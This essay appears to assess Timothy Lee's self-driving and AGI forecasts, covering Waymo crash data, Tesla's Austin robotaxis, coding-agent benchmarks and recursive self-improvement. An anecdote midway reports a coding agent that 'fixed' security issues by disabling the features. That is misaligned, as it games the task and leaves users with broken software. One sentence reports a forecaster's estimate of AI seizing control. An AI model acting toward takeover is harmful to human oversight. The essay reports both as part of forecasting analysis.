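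- Of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026, 48 were cases of another vehicle hitting a Waymo from behind.

When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were nearly always too cautious. In October 2025, a routing error sent one onto a freeway it was not cleared to use, and it stopped in the right lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Stopping when unsure is meant to be safe, but it can contribute to crashes like this one, and a count of who hit whom would not show this. Rear-end collisions are ambiguous too, because a car that brakes unexpectedly can help cause one. The reviews also depend on Waymo's own descriptions of what happened.

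Sam Tobin-Hochstadt, a reader of Understanding AI, also pointed out that Waymo's cars are expensive recent models, driven fairly slowly and mostly in good weather. Comparing them with other drivers in the same cities addresses part of this, but not the age of the cars. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software changes constantly, so miles driven on older versions may be a poor guide to the current one. Crash statistics also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. Waymo said the incidents that led to California's ban caused no collisions or injuries, so they did not worsen its crash record.

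Waymo's effect on deaths is the hardest to judge. Lee said in 2024 that human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and that he would want 200 to 400 million Waymo miles before drawing conclusions. Waymo has now driven 270 million, but human drivers would average only 2.7 fatal crashes over that distance, and about a quarter of the time they would have one or none. Waymo has been involved in at least one, in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo and another car then hit him. The strong evidence that Waymo prevents injuries makes fewer deaths likely, but the data on deaths alone are still too limited to prove it.

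### Tesla in Austin

In 2023 Lee doubted that Tesla was serious about driverless taxis, because the company had not built the local teams needed to rescue stranded cars or work with police and fire departments. A year later he predicted that once Tesla tried to remove the driver, it would find that safety required a "Waymo-style incremental rollout".

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin on June 22, 2025, with about a dozen cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each. Lee watched 78 videos of the service, covering more than 16 hours of driving, and found eight fairly minor mistakes. In Understanding AI's *What I learned watching 78 videos from Tesla's Austin robotaxis*, he wrote that the launch had exceeded his expectations and showed that Tesla was serious after all. But it also looked a lot like Waymo's start near Phoenix. Tesla served about 30 square miles, he never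 saw its robotaxis on a freeway, and the company had prepared to help the cars remotely. He could not tell how much of the smooth driving was due to remote staff.

The case for Tesla was that it would grow faster than Waymo once its software was good enough. It already makes cars with the cameras its software uses, and could build tens of thousands of robotaxis a month. Its customers' cars also collect a huge amount of driving data, and Waymo's own researchers had just found that bigger driving models trained on more data perform better.

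Lee asked Dragomir Anguelov, one of those researchers, about this, and he gave two reasons for doubt. A car has limited computing power and must react quickly, which restricts the size of the model. The study also used imitation learning, in which software learns to copy human drivers. Waymo had found that models trained only this way drive well in common situations but make mistakes in rare, dangerous ones. Reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises the software for the results of its own driving, helps in those situations, but recordings of human drivers are much less useful for this kind of training.

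According to Electrek, Musk had said the service would cover half the US population by the end of 2025 and have more than 1,000 cars in Austin within months, but neither happened. Lee wrote that autumn, in Understanding AI's *Tesla is (still) following in Waymo's footsteps*, that "scaling a robotaxi service takes years, not months".

In January 2026 Tesla began offering Austin rides with no employee on board, in "a few" cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). Tesla took seven months to go from a public service with safety drivers to a driverless one, compared with 22 months for Waymo. But Sherwood News reported soon afterwards that an independent tracker had identified only eight such cars and seen just one of them in the previous week. That summer, when investors asked about the slow rollout, Musk said safety was the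 constraint.

Tesla's progress so far supports Lee. It has taken the same steps as Waymo in roughly the same order, and it slowed down when the human had to leave the car. Tesla has not yet tested the claim that its factories will let it overtake Waymo later, because it has not had software it trusts to run a large fleet.

### How the forecasts fared

| Forecast | Outcome by early December 2026 |
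|---|---|
| Lee, 2022: a viable service is "years, not decades, away" | Right about the technology, but profits remain unproven |
| Waymo, 2023: tenfold growth in trips by summer 2024 | Right, in August 2024 |
| Cruise, 2023: $1 billion of revenue in 2025 | Wrong |
| Sam Abuelsamid, 2023: Waymo and Cruise each in 10 to 12 cities by the end of 2025 | Wrong for Cruise, two months early for Waymo |
| Lee, 2024: a driverless Tesla service is probably a few years away | Too cautious about the first rides, still open for a large service |
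| Lee, 2024: Washington gets robotaxis before Detroit | Undecided, with neither served by September 2026 |
| Waymo, February 2026: over a million weekly trips by the end of the year | Almost certainly wrong |

Lee's 2022 forecast in Full Stack Economics was clearly closer to the truth than those of people who were saying "decades". But forecasts like "years, not decades" and "a few years" are hard to get wrong. He rarely gave dates, which makes his record look better than those of the companies, whose targets anyone could check.

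Abuelsamid, an industry analyst, was less definite than the table suggests, since he said only that he "would not be surprised" by 10 to 12 cities. He also thought Cruise's revenue goal was probably achievable and would take about 6,000 cars. Even Waymo had only a quarter that many in mid-2025.

Lee said there was "no question" that Waymo would open in Washington before Detroit. The company had planned to open in both cities during 2026, according to The Mercury News' *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026*. Lee reasoned that Waymo was already testing in Washington, that the city has few freeways and little snow, and that the company would expand from south to north. He did not expect regulation to matter much. But the human-operator law that Axios described in March 2026 held Waymo back in Washington, while snowy Denver got its service in September. Lee may still be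 right that Washington will come before Detroit, but he misjudged the main obstacle.

Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, made the forecast of a million weekly trips, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). She said trips had quadrupled in 2025, and they needed to grow only about two and a half times in 2026 to meet her forecast. In mid-November, with six weeks left in the year and its cars off the freeways, Waymo was still reporting more than half a million trips a week.

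## Does the self-driving delay show that AGI timelines are too short?

Lee came to suspect that people were repeating his 2018 mistake, this time about AI in general. In January 2025, he wrote that the mood in the AI industry felt "a lot like the self-driving industry in 2018", under a headline asking whether AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach abilities such as AGI) were too aggressive. A shared mood is weak evidence, since two industries can be equally excited when only one is heading for disappointment. Lee had given fuller reasons five months earlier, in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution.

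### Why success on easy tasks can mislead

Lee's main point was that success on the easy part of a job is weak evidence about the hard part. People saw a Tesla handle the freeway and wondered how much harder a city or a crash scene could be. He thought they were making the same inference about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A routine doctor's visit is close to a checklist, so a model can probably handle it. But a good doctor also notices when a case is strange, and may connect it with something from a check-up two years before. Lee thought language models were still pretty bad at this, and that making them bigger would not necessarily help. He thought they needed a deeper improvement, which "might take a few years".

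Lee also didn't trust the run of good news to continue. Around 2014 to 2016, self-driving cars went from almost nothing to nearly working, but after everyone had raised their expectations, the surprises became disappointing. Lee compared this to reaching the far side of an S-curve, a path of growth that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. He expected AI to have periods like that too but didn't know when, and neither the S-curve nor the hype cycle he used in 2018 predicts their timing.

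Lee made the argument tentatively. He said he had no "super strong prior" and had learned to doubt confident claims that scaling would make everything work, though such claims are sometimes true. He also conceded that the two technologies differ greatly, because a driverless car has to be close to perfect to be a product at all, while a language model that makes mistakes can still be useful if the task is narrow or a person checks the output. He therefore expected a milder crash than the one in self-driving, and limited his doubts to "the really big stuff", such as AI doctors, lawyers and programmers.

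That concession weakens the comparison a lot. A person also checks Tesla's driver assistance, but the driver must watch constantly and react within a second or two, so the system saves little time. A programmer can read the code later, run tests on it and throw it away if it is bad. An unreliable system can still do a lot of work when its output is quick and easy to check.

### How Lee's view has moved

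Lee was more cautious about self-driving before he covered it closely. In 2010 he bet the writer Ryan Avent $500 on how soon self-driving cars would arrive. According to The Dish's *Learning To Drive, RIP* (2010), Avent would win if, on his infant daughter's sixteenth birthday in 2026, someone without a driver's licence could legally get into a self-driving car in Washington, give it an address in Philadelphia, and nap until it arrived. Lee doubted that consumers would have such cars before the 2030s.

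Lee won the bet, and he and Avent looked back at it in a March 2026 episode of *AI Summer*, the podcast Lee hosts with the policy analyst Dean Ball. Lee had been right for the wrong reasons. He had expected regulation to be a major obstacle, but logistics and edge cases did more to slow Waymo down.

Lee remained sceptical of short AI timelines after the January article. In April 2025 a group of researchers and writers published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI dramatically changes the world within about three years. In *Three great articles on the modest pace of AI progress*, Lee (2025) said there would be no "fast takeoff" in 2027, whereas most of his forecasts about cars had no date.

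By February 2026 Lee was arguing about much more capable systems. Ball thought coding agents, which write, run and correct software largely on their own, were close to "digital AGI". Lee was more cautious, noting that users still gave crucial guidance on how to structure the software and that the agents struggled to plan over long periods.

In the March episode Lee still saw a parallel with self-driving. Early demonstrations of ChatGPT had convinced many people that human-level intelligence was near, just as Google's early cars had convinced people that self-driving was near. But in 2024 he had doubted whether bigger models would be able to do the hard work at all, and now the bottlenecks he described were building data centres and the "glacial pace" at which large organisations reorganise around new tools. This partly revises his earlier view, since a slow rollout is compatible with AI that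 is already very able.

### Programmers, lawyers and doctors in 2026

Lee's doubts about AI programmers have held up worst. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) counts three big jumps in what language models and coding agents can do, starting with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. In July 2026 an OpenAI model beat top human programmers at a world coding competition, though Lee's colleague Kai Williams wrote in Understanding AI that human programmers weren't obsolete, "at least not yet".

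Lee may have been right that bigger models alone would not be enough. But one deeper improvement came within weeks of his interview, when OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering.

Coding agents can still fail in odd ways. Willison (2026) quotes a game developer whose team gives its agents a lot of freedom. When the team asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to apply fixes from a security review, the agent secured the insecure features by turning them off, so everything stopped working. A robotaxi that stops whenever it is unsure has much the same problem.

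*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) covers a wider range of work. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video animation, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

This is a large gain in ability, about sixteenfold in 13 months, but a client who accepted every result unchecked would still get substandard work nearly six times in ten. That failure rate matters less if the agent nearly always succeeds on certain kinds of project, because clients can learn which ones to give it. If it has a 41% chance of success on every project, they have to check everything. The overall score isn't enough to tell which is the case.

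OpenAI's data on its own research suggest that its agents' success depends heavily on the type of task. Across its research tasks, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) also estimated that in October the agents completed, unaided, 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate doubled, but the failure rate, which matters more to someone hoping to stop supervising the agents, fell by less than a third, from 77% to 54%.

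Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses this data to argue against the best-known forecasts. He compares estimates of the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time. Those extrapolated from tests by METR, a group that measures AI abilities, are 33 times longer than what OpenAI sees internally, and those in the original AI 2027 scenario are 111 times longer. But researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and if they hand over harder ones as the agents improve, the internal figures will understate progress.

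In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) measured reliability more directly. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on every repeated try and close variant of a question. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get five answers in a row right about 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86).

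Lee's old figure for Waymo implies that a test car in 2016 finished 99.8% of ten-mile trips without help, which was still nowhere near good enough to remove the driver. The best language models of 2026 are less reliable than that on questions most people find easy, although most of their mistakes do much less harm. Vance made a similar point in *Humans are very reliable agents* in 2022, when self-driving seemed to have stalled while other kinds of AI improved quickly. She thought the biggest reason for the difference was that benchmarks measure average performance, while driving requires reliability.

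None of these tests covers the practice of law or medicine, so Lee's doubts about AI lawyers and doctors are harder to judge. An average score can also hide failures in the strange cases he worried about.

### What others took from the same history

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, lost a series of bets on self-driving cars. In April 2016 he gave a 60% chance that people would be able to hail one in ten US cities by July 2023, and he made about a dozen bets at even odds.

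He remembers the period differently from Lee. Most people he asked thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. In his view, the wild optimism came mainly from headlines, company valuations and Musk. He believes the reverse is true of AGI, because the researchers he most respects expected it sooner than he did. His sample was small and personal, but it fairly challenges the idea that experts in general were too optimistic about self-driving cars.

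Christiano thinks that with more experience he would have said 30% to 40% in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. He concludes that people should have wide error bars and give only slightly more weight to scepticism. He also doubts that reliability will hold back software as much as it held back driving. Most minutes of driving are easy, and the main job is to avoid mistakes in the rare hard ones. Software engineers, by contrast, can test their work and take their time.

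In July 2023, Lee guessed that robotaxis would take about two and a half more years to reach ten of the 50 largest US cities. Waymo opened in its tenth city in February 2026, almost exactly on time, although one of the ten, Orlando, isn't among the 50 largest. The cars already worked by 2023, so he only had to predict the rollout. Wide error bars also leave room for very fast progress. According to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), Christiano now thinks the chance that AI seizes control in the next year is closer to 10% than to 1%.

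Karpathy, who was misled by his perfect ride in a Google car, thinks the gap between demonstration and product is widest where failure does the most harm. In October 2025 he said this applied to serious software, where one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people, but not to casual projects. He called the work a "march of nines", in which each extra nine of reliability takes about the same effort, but Waymo's Dolgov cited a rule that each nine takes ten times as much effort as the one before. The difference matters for forecasting because going from 99% to 99.99% takes two more equal steps on Karpathy's rule, while on Dolgov's the first step takes ten times as much work as the last nine did, and the second a hundred times.

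Karpathy had also found coding agents of little use on one of his own projects that autumn. In February 2026 he wrote that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (Willison 2026). He still had "a number of asterisks", and an agent that works well under a programmer's supervision may be several nines of reliability short of working alone. But the change took months rather than the years it took in self-driving.

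The roboticist Rodney Brooks made some of the most careful sceptical forecasts. In a list of dated predictions published on January 1, 2018, he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service before 2022, even one with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours. This was much more accurate than the companies' forecasts. But he overestimated the delay for a service that let riders choose their pick-up and drop-off points. He said it would come no earlier than 2032, and Waymo had one in San Francisco by 2024.

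### AI that helps to build AI

A self-driving car doesn't help its engineers build the next one, but AI that can program may speed up AI research. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* describes the strong form of this idea, recursive self-improvement, as a closed loop in which AI improves itself and each new version does so more efficiently. If the loop works, AI could get through its long tail of rare cases much faster than Waymo did.

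The first half of this is already happening. According to Way Into AI, METR found that AI was roughly doubling Anthropic's pace of research. The forecasters behind AI 2027 moved their dates later during 2025, but mainly because of that finding, they now think a superhuman AI researcher will most likely arrive in 2027. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic warned that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Most of the evidence comes from AI companies, but Lee's forecast of no fast takeoff in 2027 looks less likely to be right than when he made it.

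A doubled pace is still much slower than an explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds mathematically that the length of each round of the loop is crucial. Suppose the first round takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total, 12 + 6 + 3 + …, is 24 months, so in theory an unlimited number of rounds fits into two years. That cannot happen if every round takes at least, say, three months because someone has to train a large model or build a data centre, though progress could still be very fast.

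Real-world testing can slow the loop as well. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Waymo, which has had to evaluate each stage in painstaking field trials, with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Much of programming and mathematics is closer to chess than to driving because a computer can check many of the results, but running a business is more like driving. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, a July 2026 podcast episode, treats the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting. Researchers are still studying it with improvised tests, such as having an AI manage a real café.

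Even very capable AI might spread slowly. The economist Ben Jones said on a Kellogg School of Management podcast (2026) that automation creates bottlenecks only humans can solve, and that these set the pace of the whole economy. This fits Lee's recent emphasis on slow organisations. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) disagreed with that kind of explanation. After spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to do simple jobs such as tidying transcripts, he concluded that big companies were slow to use them because the models lacked basic abilities, not because managers were stodgy. If he was right, adoption could speed up sharply once models gain those abilities.

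### Ability, reliability and use

When forecasters say that AI will do a job by a certain date, they can mean that it will be able to do the job, that it will be reliable enough to do it unsupervised, or that people will be using it widely. In self-driving, these milestones were years apart. Karpathy had his faultless ride around 2014, Waymo opened a small driverless service to the public in 2020, and in late 2026 it was in 14 cities. Language models, by contrast, had millions of users long before they were reliable, because the users could check the answers.

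Confusing ability with use makes the self-driving record look more relevant than it is. In his critique *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus includes driverless cars in a history of broken AI promises. He writes that people heard in 2012 that everyone would have them by 2017, and that they exist in about 10 of the world's 20,000 cities. Those figures describe use, but the central forecast in AI 2027 is about ability, which a system could reach while most companies were still deciding whether to buy it.

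The self-driving record is most informative about unsupervised work where mistakes have serious consequences and can be found only through real-world use. It also provides some evidence about how long companies take to build a physical service, but only weak evidence about when an ability will first appear. Its relevance to AGI falls somewhere in between, because AGI is usually defined by what a system can do, but few people would say that a system can do a job if it fails half the time.

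The self-driving delay is also only one case, and people remember it because the forecasts failed so publicly. Christiano says his own AI forecasts have missed about equally often in both directions. Someone who looked at mathematics instead would draw the opposite conclusion. In August 2026, Understanding AI published Williams's interviews with 20 mathematicians who were coming to terms with the possibility that AI might surpass them.

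Even if the self-driving delay were a perfect guide to AGI, we wouldn't know how much to lengthen a forecast, because self-driving predictions missed by different amounts. Christiano allowed a little over seven years for self-driving cars to reach ten cities, and Waymo took almost ten years, about a third longer. Musk allowed two years for full autonomy, and Tesla took ten to offer driverless rides in a few cars. Lengthening a three-year AGI forecast by the same proportions gives a range of four to fifteen years. That range is a good reason to doubt anyone who is sure of 2027 or 2028, but it doesn't rule those years out.
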